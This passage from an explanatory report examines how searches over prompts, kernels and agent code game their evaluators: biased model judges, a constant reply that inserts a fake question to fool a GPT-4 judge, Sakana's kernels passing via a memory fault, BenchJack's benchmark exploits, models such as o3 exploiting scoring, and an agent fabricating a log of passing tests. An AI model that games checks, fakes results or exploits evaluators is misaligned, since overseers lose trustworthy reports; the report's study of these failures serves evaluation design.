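A pipeline can also fit the behavior of the inner model used during the search. To test this, Li and colleagues gave the edited surroundings to models that the search had not targeted and ran them on held-out tasks. The table shows the change from the original surroundings.

| Benchmark | Model | Cost | Success rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Claude Haiku 4.5 (target) | −73% | +14.3 |
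| | Claude Haiku 5.5 | −69% | +12.1 |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | −89% | +5.5 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | −77% | +4.8 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | −68% | +1.3 |
| Workspace-Bench | GPT-5.4 mini (target) | −48% | +3.3 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | −58% | +1.1 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | −56% | −1.1 |
| Data-Eng-Bench | GPT-5.6 Luna (target) | −53% | +3.2 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | −57% | −1.4 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | −50% | −0.5 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | −36% | +0.9 |

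The cost savings transferred in all nine cases, and some were larger than the target model's. Because the tasks and models were both new, this is strong evidence that the savings didn't come from overfitting. The transfer also makes sense given the edits, which included converting spreadsheets to plain text and listing where to find each file.

Success rates transferred less reliably. On each benchmark the target model gained the most, and in three of the nine other cases the success rate fell slightly. These drops are small enough to be noise, since the test sets for these two benchmarks contain only 80 and 73 tasks.

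Target models may have gained more because the edits suited them or because they had more room to improve. On AutomationBench and Workspace-Bench, the target was also the weakest model in the table. On AutomationBench, Haiku 4.5 originally completed 2.3 percent of the tasks and Opus 5 completed 33.8 percent. Data-Eng-Bench fits the second explanation less well, because Haiku 4.5 started far below the target there (26.9 percent against 50.7) and still gained less. With only 73 tasks, that difference could be noise. Running a separate search with Opus 5 as the target would help to separate the two explanations. If Opus 5 still gained only about a point, a poor fit with the edits found for Haiku 4.5 would not explain its small gain.

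## Searches that learn the preferences of a model judge

When a task has no labelled answers, developers often use a model judge as the evaluator. If the judge overrates some feature of an answer, an outer search can raise the score by adding that feature, which widens the validity gap.

### How a judge produces a score

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A candidate's score is the share of comparisons it wins. With numeric grading, the judge reads one answer and gives it a number. With a rubric, the judge marks each criterion as met or not, and a program adds up the weights of those met.

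Whether a judge grades replies or compares them directly affects how much real information the search gets. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested a grading judge on 5,000 prompts with four replies each. The judge's grades correlated with reference labels at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters for selection. Keeping the top-graded reply captured 21 percent of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over a random pick. In a separate test with two replies per prompt, having the judge compare the replies directly raised that share from 21.1 to 61.2 percent, partly because numeric grades often tie.

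### Which biases judges have

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, took pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, changed a single feature, and counted how often the judge's verdict changed. They subtracted the changes that occurred when they sent the same prompt again. The judges included two language models from 2024 and five from 2026.

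- **Position.** Swapping the two answers changed 37 and 21 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance for the 2024 models, but at most 6 for the 2026 models.
- **Length.** GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding. All five 2026 models penalized it, often enough to reject the better answer when it was the padded one.
- **Tone.** Rewriting an answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone still changed many verdicts. The test did not include a confident tone.
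- **Citations.** Adding an invented citation to the better answer often turned the 2026 models against it. Some of the citations were implausible, so this may partly be good judgement.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99 to 42 percent. GPT-4-Turbo did the rewriting and may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop.

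Style can also hide serious faults. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a model judge that gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional naming. A human expert gave it 1 because it leaked memory until it crashed.

Judges can also favour answers that resemble their own. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which judges preferred output from themselves, from their own model family, or from models that behave similarly. Some of that preference may be deserved, since a judge's own family may write better answers. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges of combined text and images also tended to favour their own output. Those judges were more sensitive to length than to position, and some strongly preferred longer answers, so not all judges penalise padding.

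### Why a search finds a bias before a real improvement

Suppose the company from the earlier example compares prompts by pairwise judging on its 200 questions. One edit makes answers longer but no more accurate, and the judge picks the longer answer 60 percent of the time. A second edit corrects 4 percent of the answers. The judge picks the corrected answer 90 percent of the time and chooses at random on the other 96 percent of questions. The second edit therefore wins 0.96 × 50 + 0.04 × 90 = 51.6 percent of comparisons with the current prompt.

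| Edit | True gain in accuracy | Expected win rate | Chance of winning most of 200 comparisons | Comparisons needed for a lead of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral rewording | 0 points | 50% | 47% | – |
| Corrects 4 percent of answers | 4 points | 51.6% | 65% | about 3,900 |
| Makes answers longer | 0 points | 60% | over 99% | about 100 |

The search will miss the useful edit about a third of the time and almost never miss the one that lengthens answers. If the two edits compete directly, and the judge still picks the corrected answer nine times out of ten where there is one, the longer version wins 58 percent of comparisons. A search that keeps only one winner therefore keeps the lengthening edit, though a search that can combine edits may keep both.

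*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. The noise averages out over many questions, but a bias that favours the same feature on every question does not. A larger search set therefore reduces overfitting while making the judge's bias easier for the search to find.

On 2,000 fresh questions, the longer prompt would again win about 60 percent of comparisons. The sampling gap is close to zero, and the whole gain comes from the validity gap. As in hyperparameter tuning, a search needs only random edits and a rule that keeps the winner to learn the judge's preferences.

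### Constant replies and self-refinement in 2024

In an early demonstration, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested programs that gave the same reply to every question. As described in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, they submitted these programs to three leaderboards that used a version of GPT-4 as the judge. Replies that only praised themselves won less than 1 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 instructions. A more elaborate reply imitated the layout of the judge's form and inserted a fake question with two empty answers. The judge treated these as the real entries, and its tendency to prefer the first of two equal answers led it to favor the submitted reply.

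Zheng and colleagues then used random search to tune a string of text placed before the reply. For AlpacaEval, they tuned the string on ten public instructions from another dataset.

| Leaderboard | Hand-written reply | With the searched text | Best verified real model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate (%) | 59.5 | 76.9 | 51.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | 76.8 | 86.5 | 57.5 |
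| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate (%) | 67.2 | 83.0 | 82.6 |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if its replies were as long as its opponent's. AlpacaEval introduced it to stop models from winning by writing longer replies, but here the correction raised the cheat's score because its constant reply was short.

The replies worked on instructions the search had never used, as expected from the validity gap. But people designed the main trick, so although the experiment shows how badly a 2023 judge could fail, it doesn't measure how often an ordinary search would find such a failure.

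Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, studied a loop that nobody had designed to exploit its grader. One copy of a language model edited a college application essay, and another graded it against a rubric and gave feedback. They ran five rounds on each of 23 essays, under four settings that varied how much of the earlier exchange each copy was given. Three human annotators graded each version without seeing the others.

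With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high in the last round, while the human scores fell. Grammar was the only criterion on which both sets of scores kept improving. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still inflated, but the human scores rose in the later rounds.

The same GPT-3.5 judge gave scores close to the human scores when it graded each essay without the earlier exchange. The gap between judge and human scores was also not significant when the editor and judge saw different amounts of that exchange. Much of the inflation therefore came from the shared conversation, not from a fixed preference that the editor had learned to satisfy. An outer search that starts the judge afresh for each candidate would avoid this source of inflation, though any stable bias in the judge would remain.

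### Prompt searches against a judge

Wahi reports a more direct case from a commercial system that checks contracts. An agent flagged faulty clauses and explained why, and a judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's. A search rewrote the agent's prompt, adding an opening paragraph full of the terms the judge looked for. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, while the agent's precision in finding faults did not change.

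The mechanism is clear, but the size of the effect is less certain because Wahi ran each test once and gives no figures for precision. The suites that scored explanations had at most 19 cases each. No single set that small can produce both 23.1 and 80.0 percent, so the two rates probably cover different numbers of cases.

On Wahi's largest suite, a search raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. This is some evidence against overfitting, although the held-out gain is only two cases. But a language model judged both sets, so the result doesn't show whether the contract edits got better.

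Other searches have made real progress with a judge. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) had a judge choose between pairs of prompts and used correct answers only to check the result. Its method was the most accurate label-free method on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks. On two of the other three, the chosen prompt scored about 2 to 3 points lower than using no added instructions, a difference within the variation between runs.

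On the third task, geometry, choosing the prompt by correct answers instead of by the judge's preferences gave 11.4 points more. When two geometry answers differed, the judge, Llama-3.3-70B, picked the right one only slightly more often than chance. Replacing it with Claude 4.5 Sonnet led to better prompts. The prompt chosen with the weak judge still beat no instructions by 16 points, so the harm was mostly a missed improvement. These tasks have definite answers, and the judge's instructions put correctness first, so style has less influence on its choices. Open-ended tasks, such as writing explanations, offer much less protection against a judge that favors style.

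There is little direct evidence about pipelines with several parts. Wu and colleagues tuned single prompts, and Wahi's account is one engineer's field report. A judge given only the final answer might reward a more polished writing step even if document retrieval stays poor, but neither study measured how much each component contributed to the gains.

### Overoptimization curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports the standard experiment on how far a search can push an imperfect score before true quality falls. It replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model, a network that scores answers, and trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's labels. It then raised the proxy score through reinforcement learning, which changes the answering model's weights, and through best-of-*n* sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of *n* answers without changing the weights.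 With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell.

For best-of-*n*, the gain in gold score follows

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d^2=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain in quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and disappears at *d* = α/β. With invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at *d* = 2, or about 150 answers per question, and disappears at *d* = 4, or about 24 million. A modest best-of-*n* search can therefore improve quality even if the score it returns is inflated.

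Later work has confirmed the pattern in methods that do not update the model's weights. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that a rise followed by a fall is typical of a broad class of these methods, and proposes limiting how strongly selection relies on the proxy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) measured best-of-*n* curves with 8,192 answers per prompt and proxies trained on *M* = 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that selection could reach grew roughly in line with √(ln *M*), which increases by only 40 percent over that 500-fold range of *M*.

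These experiments use a learned reward model to select individual answers, and none traces the same curve for a search over prompts or pipelines. The distance *d* is also hard to control in a prompt search, because one added line can change a model's behaviour completely. Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) acknowledges that the contract case is not a controlled measurement of a full curve.

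True accuracy doesn't always fall, either. In the company's example, it stays flat because longer answers are no less accurate, but it would fall if the extra text introduced mistakes. To see whether quality falls, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores each version with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A constant bias in either judge can create a gap between their scores, but it can't make one judge's scores rise while the other's fall.

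Answers that exploit a model judge can look normal. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), which used reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, the answers that fooled the judge were ordinary wrong solutions.

### Judge panels

Developers often respond by averaging the scores of several judges. Afrin and Shihab tested this by choosing the best of 32 answers to mathematics problems. Compared with single judges, a panel of five cut the overstatement of the winner's score by 0.107 and raised the share of correct winners by 2.8 percentage points. The gain was small, partly because the model solved only about 3 percent of the problems, so there were few correct answers to find.

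Panels help less than their size suggests because judges make many of the same mistakes. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation φ, the panel carries as much information as

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured φ = 0.391 for nine judges from seven model families on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. That gives 2.18 effective judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. The panel was 72.0 percent accurate overall, while its best member reached 71.8. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten judges were worth 3.51, and that changing the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors.

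A majority vote can strengthen a shared bias. Suppose each of five judges prefers the longer answer 60 percent of the time, and their votes are otherwise independent. The longer answer then wins the majority vote 68 percent of the time, so the search discovers sooner that longer answers win. A panel protects against this if its members have opposing biases, for instance if some reward padding and others penalize it.

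### Rubrics and bias corrections

A detailed rubric leaves less to the judge's taste, but the judge still decides whether an answer meets each criterion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave different kinds of judges identical criteria. The judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels on criteria with graded levels. Sending uncertain cases from one judge to another improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

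Wahi tried to improve a judge of code quality by rewriting its rubric. Four rounds of stricter definitions, score caps and verification steps did not raise the judge's exact agreement with the reference scores above the initial 46.3 percent. Making the judge write its reasons before its score then raised agreement from 42.6 to 51.9 percent. On 54 repositories, that is five more matches than in the previous round and three more than with the original rubric. A tuned model, rather than human experts, supplied the reference scores for 39 of the repositories, so the result is only suggestive.

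A judge can also overfit its tuning data. One of Wahi's judge prompts reached 80 percent agreement on the 15 repositories used to tune it, but 51.9 percent on the full set.

Correcting for a single bias works best when the bias has a simple structure. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the judge's probabilities removes position bias by construction, but doubles the number of judge calls. Length bias is harder to correct because longer answers are sometimes better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested a length correction when training model weights and found that it did not relieve overoptimization and may have made it worse.

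A newer judge can replace one exploitable bias with another. A search that learned to pad answers for GPT-3.5 Turbo would lose points with the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested. But if those judges penalize real citations as they do invented ones, which nobody has yet tested, a search run against them could gain points by removing citations, including genuine ones that readers need.

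## Searches that exploit faults in the scoring code

A search for faster programs doesn't need a model judge, because the evaluator can run each candidate, check its output and time it. But the evaluator is also a program, and if it has a fault, a candidate can get a high score while doing little or none of the work.

### How a search scores fast code

Much of the evidence comes from kernels, small programs that carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a GPU. KernelBench, the standard benchmark for kernels written by language models, has 250 tasks. Each one supplies a reference program in PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, and asks for a faster replacement. A typical evaluator scores a candidate in four steps:

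1. It compiles the candidate and draws random inputs.
2. It runs the reference and the candidate on those inputs.
3. It compares the two outputs, allowing for small rounding differences.
4. It times both programs.

If *T*<sub>ref</sub> and *T*<sub>cand</sub> are the two measured times, the score is

$$\text{speed-up}=\begin{cases}T_{\text{ref}}/T_{\text{cand}} & \text{if the outputs match,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

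A fault can affect any part of this formula. The comparison can accept an output that the candidate never computed, for example because the reference's answer is still in memory or almost every test input gives the same answer. The timer can miss part of the candidate's work. The reference can be so slow that any sensible program is faster. Some evaluators also run the candidate in the same process as the scoring code, which may let the candidate change the result directly.

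Such faults do more damage in a search than in a single test. Suppose the reference takes 15 milliseconds and the best working kernel takes 10, a speed-up of 1.5. A kernel that returns without computing anything might take 0.15 milliseconds. If the comparison fails to reject it, it gets a speed-up of 100 and ranks above every working kernel. If 2 percent of candidates trigger the fault by accident, about 55 percent of searches that try 40 candidates will include at least one such kernel and return it as the winner.

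The false speed-up would reappear on fresh random inputs, so this is a validity gap. Timing each kernel more carefully would not reduce it.

### Precedents from older searches

Searches found faults of this kind long before language models could write code. Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat developed around 1980, invented rules of thumb and rated each one by the discoveries it had contributed to. One rule earned almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program found something valuable.

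*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Joel Lehman and colleagues, 2018) collects similar stories about programs and simulated organisms that evolve through random changes and selection. In one, a search had to repair a faulty sorting program. The winning version always returned an empty list, which passed because the test only checked that nothing in the output was out of order.

The random changes in these searches did not depend on any understanding of the evaluator. The number of published cases is a poor guide to how often such exploits occur. According to the collection, researchers usually fix the bug and move on, and the stories spread mainly by word of mouth.

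### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known recent case is a kernel search by the Japanese company Sakana AI. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, describe a search with four stages:

1. A language model rewrites the PyTorch reference as a plain function with all its parameters listed as inputs.
2. A language model translates the function into CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming GPUs. A program checks the output against the reference and returns a summary of any errors for the next attempt.
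3. An evolutionary loop tries to make the working kernel faster. It produces ten generations of four kernels, using four language models. The prompt shows up to five earlier kernels that passed the check, sorted from slowest to fastest, along with data on where the time goes.
4. An archive stores the successful kernels and supplies related ones as examples for new tasks.

On 20 February 2025, Sakana reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch on 186 of the 250 KernelBench tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks. The announcement emphasized the company's claim of speed-ups of 10 to 100 times for common operations (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). Those figures came from the extreme end of the results, where a fault in the evaluator would have the most effect.

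Sakana had seen warning signs. According to Halfacree, the company had already discarded some early results because kernels reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. Six days before the announcement, METR, an organization that tests AI models, had published its own kernel study after removing flawed tasks from KernelBench. Lange and colleagues kept all the tasks so they could compare their results with earlier ones. They checked their top kernels for accuracy and obvious tricks, but these checks did not detect the problem.

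A Twitter user, @main_horse, then tested some of the published kernels and found that the search had used a memory fault in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check. Import AI (2025), Jack Clark's newsletter, compared this to a student marking their own homework. This may have been the same kind of fault that produced the discarded results, since a kernel that returns a leftover reference answer passes any comparison with that answer.

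Sakana amended the paper to credit @main_horse and to acknowledge that the exploit had occurred "in a small percentage of cases". By 24 February, outside analysis had failed to confirm the claimed speed-ups, and the company issued a fuller statement. It changed its description to "a number of cases" and said the search could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. It also apologized and promised a revised paper.

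Even a small percentage could have mattered a great deal, depending on whether it was a share of all the kernels or only of the winners. The search could also have spread an exploit. A false result that passed the check would appear in the next prompt as the fastest example to build on, and it could then have reached other tasks through the archive.

### What the repaired evaluation showed

In September, the same team published its repaired evaluation in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which tested a newer version of the search on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 on all 200 tasks but 1.49 after the team excluded flawed ones. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), a later paper on kernel search, lists the September paper as the revised version of the February paper. However, the new search used different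 language models, so its speed-ups do not directly correct the February results.

The filter excluded nearly 90 tasks, including all four fused operations (several steps combined in one kernel) that Sakana had highlighted in February. The table shows these four and the diagonal matrix task, with the speed-ups over PyTorch that Sakana originally reported.

| Task | Speed-up after translation | Speed-up after optimization | Reason for exclusion |
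|---|---|---|---|
| 3D convolution, normalization, average | 112 | 85 | Output hardly depends on the input |
| Transposed 3D convolution, average, softmax | 59 | 84 | Output hardly depends on the input; wasteful reference |
| Multiplication by a diagonal matrix | 40 | 57 | Wasteful reference |
| Matrix multiplication, sum, maximum | 11 | 21 | Wasteful reference |
| Matrix multiplication, dropout, average, softmax | 6 | 7 | Output hardly depends on the input; wasteful reference |

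In the second task, a kernel can skip the work and still be correct. At each position, the reference averages many values into one number, then applies softmax, which turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so the compute-intensive convolution before it has no effect on the output. In the September experiments, a kernel that filled in this 1 directly ran 124 times as fast as the reference. No correctness test could reject it, because its output is right for every input. The fault is in the task, which doesn't measure how well the search can speed up a convolution.

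Multiplying a matrix by a diagonal matrix only requires scaling each of its rows. The reference implementation builds the full diagonal matrix, zeros included, and multiplies the two. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes a billion multiplications instead of a million. A kernel that scales the rows is correct and useful, but most of its speed-up would probably disappear if the reference implementation did the same.

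Sakana's February search therefore had at least two problems that need different remedies. A stricter check would catch kernels that return a leftover answer, but the tasks in the table need a better reference or a different operation. Some of the largest speed-ups appeared during translation, when the prompts asked only for correct code, so the evolutionary loop was not necessary to produce them.

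The figure of 1.49 may understate what the search achieved. About 60 of the excluded tasks were left out only because Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the reference to be inefficient, and some speed-ups on those tasks may be useful. If both averages are simple means over tasks, the excluded tasks had an average speed-up of about 5.2, which combines real improvements with meaningless ones.

Lange and colleagues also built a new benchmark that tests each kernel with several starting values and input sizes and measures time in more than one way. On its tasks, the search reached speed-ups of up to 2.5x. Kernels for two simple operations lost speed on input sizes other than the one used in the search, but a kernel for a block of an image-recognition network kept its advantage.

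The new search includes three model judges that check each kernel for compilation, memory and numerical errors before it runs. They were 73 to 82 percent accurate and raised the share of valid kernels among those tested from 55–70 percent to 80–85 percent. This saves GPU time, but judges with this error rate could not replace the tests.

### Faster kernels that do not speed up training

A kernel can pass every check and still be useless in a real program. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 study that preceded their SpecBench benchmark, Zhao and colleagues measured how often this happens. They ran the same search with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 for 100 steps per task, with three runs for each combination of model and task.

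For 43 KernelBench tasks, the search received feedback on how much faster each kernel ran alone. The researchers then put the kernel into a full neural network training program and measured training speed. They labelled a result as reward hacking if the kernel ran faster alone but training did not speed up, or if the training program failed. They also used ten tasks from ALE-Bench, which involve writing algorithms for problems such as scheduling and packing. For these tasks, the search received scores on a few test cases, and the researchers evaluated the results on the full hidden set.

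Across all configurations, 73.8 percent of the kernel results and 46.8 percent of the algorithm results improved the visible score without improving the hidden one. On the kernel tasks, the share with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. The abstract calls these two differences hacking rates, but the main text describes them as a gap.

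The study's "reward hacking" label covers much more than exploits. Some kernels did use exploits, such as switching off calculations needed for training or handling only a narrow range of input sizes. But if an operation takes up 2 percent of training time, a kernel that runs it twice as fast speeds up training by only about 1 percent, and a small measurement error or the overhead of connecting the kernel could hide that gain. The study would then count the kernel as reward hacking even though it does what the task requested. On ALE-Bench, the label mostly means ordinary overfitting to the visible test cases. The study therefore shows that most of the measured gains did not carry over, but it does not show that three quarters of the kernels used exploits.

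The growth with more steps still suggests that early steps produce most of the real improvements, while later ones increasingly find changes that improve only the visible score. It doesn't show how much of the growth came from deliberate tricks, since kernels that run faster only in isolation would produce the same pattern.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether self-critique would reduce reward hacking. In four of the five configurations, the search sometimes paused, had the model review its past edits and scores for signs of reward hacking, and added any warning to later prompts. The table gives the percentage of results labelled as reward hacking.

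| When the model reviewed its work | Kernel tasks | Algorithm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5 | 44.1 |
| After 10 percent of steps | 81.6 | 39.8 |
| After 15 percent of steps | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| After 20 percent of steps | 79.9 | 53.6 |
| After each new best score | 59.1 | 64.8 |

Reviewing 15 percent of steps helped but reviewing 10 or 20 percent did not, and there is no obvious reason for the difference, so the result may not be reliable. Reviewing each new best score makes more sense, because a false gain would trigger a review immediately. This method had the lowest rate on kernels but the highest on algorithms, which had only ten tasks. Self-critique left the scoring rule unchanged, so a candidate with a false gain could still win.

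More searching does not always produce more exploits. Srikanth and colleagues tested agents from their eight-day search on a subset of KernelBench. The search had selected agents by their scores on other tasks, so a trick that worked only on kernels would not have helped an agent get selected. The original agent had a reward hacking rate of 55 percent. An agent from the middle of the search had a rate of 39 percent, the same as an agent designed by people, and a later one had a rate of 32 percent. The experiment did not identify which rewrites caused the decline.

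### Loose verifiers in mathematics

AlphaEvolve, a search program from Google DeepMind, uses language models to rewrite code that constructs mathematical objects. The user supplies a verifier, a program that checks and scores each object. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), in which mathematicians describe using AlphaEvolve on many problems, concludes that the choice of verifier strongly affects the search's performance and the quality of its results.

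*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) describes a simple verifier. The evolving code proposes a list of centres for a set of circles. A fixed program rejects malformed lists, computes the circles' radius from the centres and returns it as the score. This is safer than timing a kernel because the candidate supplies only a list of numbers, and a separate program calculates the score from it.

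A verifier can be too loose even when its code works as intended. Suppose a problem requires a function that is never negative between 0 and 1, and the verifier tests it at points 0.001 apart. A search for the highest score may find a function that dips below zero between those points. Testing ten times as many points would narrow the possible dips but not rule them out.

A margin can rule them out if the function's slope has a known limit. If the slope is never steeper than *L* and the test points are *h* apart, every location is within *h*/2 of a test point, so

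$$f(x)\ \ge\ f(\text{nearest test point})-\tfrac{Lh}{2}.$$

With *L* = 10 and *h* = 0.001, the verifier only needs to check that the value is at least 0.005 at every test point. This may reject some valid functions, but it accepts no invalid ones (apart from rounding errors).

Mathematicians also have a final check that kernel developers usually lack, which is proof. The combinatorics paper emphasizes that AlphaEvolve does not prove theorems. People must design a score that reflects the intended mathematics, interpret the result as a conjecture and then prove it. A loose verifier can waste weeks of searching, but attempting the proof should expose a false construction.

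### The BenchJack audit of agent benchmarks

Faults in scoring code are also common in benchmarks for AI agents, which developers can use as the evaluator in an outer search. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an auditing program called BenchJack and applied it to ten popular benchmarks in areas including programming, web browsing and desktop computer use.

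BenchJack directs a coding agent to map how a benchmark runs and scores answers, look for known types of flaws, and then try to build an exploit that gets the highest score without solving any task. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official procedure and may use only the information and actions available to a model being tested.

The audit found 219 flaws, and its exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. The exception was AgentBench, a collection of very different tasks, where the exploit worked on less than 90 percent of its tasks. The high scores came mostly from a few flaws that affected every task in a benchmark, while many of the others affected only one task. The table counts the benchmarks in which each type of flaw was major, and some benchmarks had two major types.

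| Type of flaw | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The agent and the evaluator share an environment | 4 |
| The evaluator trusts results that the agent can change | 4 |
| The agent can reach the correct answers | 2 |
| The evaluator runs code or commands supplied by the agent | 2 |
| The evaluator accepts loosely matching text | 1 |
| The scoring rules have gaps | 1 |
| The answer can contain instructions to a model judge | 0 |
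| The agent has unnecessary permissions | 0 |

In SWE-bench Verified, the agent submits a change to a software project, and the evaluator runs tests in an environment that includes the change. The evaluator restores the original test files, but the change can still alter how the environment reports the results, so a submission can cause failing tests to be reported as passed.

These results show what a determined auditor can exploit, but they don't measure how often an ordinary agent or search does so. BenchJack's agent read the benchmark's code in order to cheat, while a search that sees only scores would have to find a flaw by trial and error. Wang and colleagues also cite two reports of models cheating without being asked to. In one, the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 got about a quarter of its correct SWE-bench answers by copying the official fixes from the project's history. In the other,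 METR found that OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the scoring in more than 30 percent of evaluation runs.

*hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports a growing number of similar cases on GSO, a benchmark of realistic code-optimization tasks, in which models exploited the evaluation software instead of making the code faster. On another benchmark, SpecBench, one agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that this risk is especially high for agents because they can often run code or access the internet.

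### Why patches often fail

Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. One round of repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits. But BenchJack found new ones when it searched again, and the repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. Where the agent and the evaluator ran in the same process, the new exploits bypassed the repair, and fixing those benchmarks would require separating the two.

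On the four benchmarks with better designs, three rounds of auditing and repair reduced the share of exploitable tasks from near 100 percent to below 10 percent. On two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, it fell to zero, meaning that BenchJack could no longer find an exploit, though another auditor might.

Many developers limit what a search can edit. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes a workflow in which agents can change only the kernel, while the evaluation code, data and reference programs stay fixed. This prevents a candidate from rewriting its own test, but it would not have been enough in Sakana's case, where the models also wrote only kernels. The exploit worked because the evaluator had to run those kernels.

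Running a kernel several times can catch some faults. The startup Wafer describes a kernel that used more of the GPU's fast shared memory than was available. The kernel read whatever values were at the overflowing addresses, but it could still pass a comparison that allowed small differences. Wafer now runs each kernel repeatedly and rejects it if the output changes by even one bit. This check may reject some good kernels, because adding numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the sum. It would also miss a kernel that returned the same stored answer every time.

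## Agents that rewrite their own code under a score

Some outer searches use an AI agent's own code as the candidate. The agent edits its code, a benchmark scores the edited version, and that version may then write the next edit. A false score can do more damage here than in a search for fast kernels, because it can also determine which program writes later candidates.

The idea of an agent that rewrites its own code goes back to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for AI agents, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) uses benchmark scores instead. This makes the idea workable but opens it to metric gaming.

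### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The candidate is a coding agent, consisting of a language model with fixed weights and the Python code that gives it instructions and tools. The archive starts with one simple agent. Each round has five steps:

1. The search picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. A language model reads the logs of the parent's benchmark attempts and proposes one improvement.
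3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The benchmark scores the new agent on a few tasks, then on more if it does well.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The agents cannot change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive.

In 80 rounds, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. About a third of the gain did not carry over to the full benchmark. The standard error on 50 tasks is nearly 7 points, so the winner's curse could explain the loss. Much of the remaining improvement looks real, since the best agent from the SWE-bench search scored 28.9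 percent on Polyglot, which that search had never used.

### The tool-use experiment

Zhang and colleagues noticed that when its context was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside these agents, sometimes wrote out a command and its result as plain text without running anything. In one case, it produced a log showing six passed tests, although none had run. Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, adds in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the false log stayed in the agent's context, so the agent later treated its code as having passed.

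Sakana describes the false log as reward hacking, although inventing a log does not by itself raise the benchmark score, because SWE-bench runs its own tests on the finished code. A clearer case of reward hacking came from a second experiment, in which the researchers set the search to reduce invented tool use.

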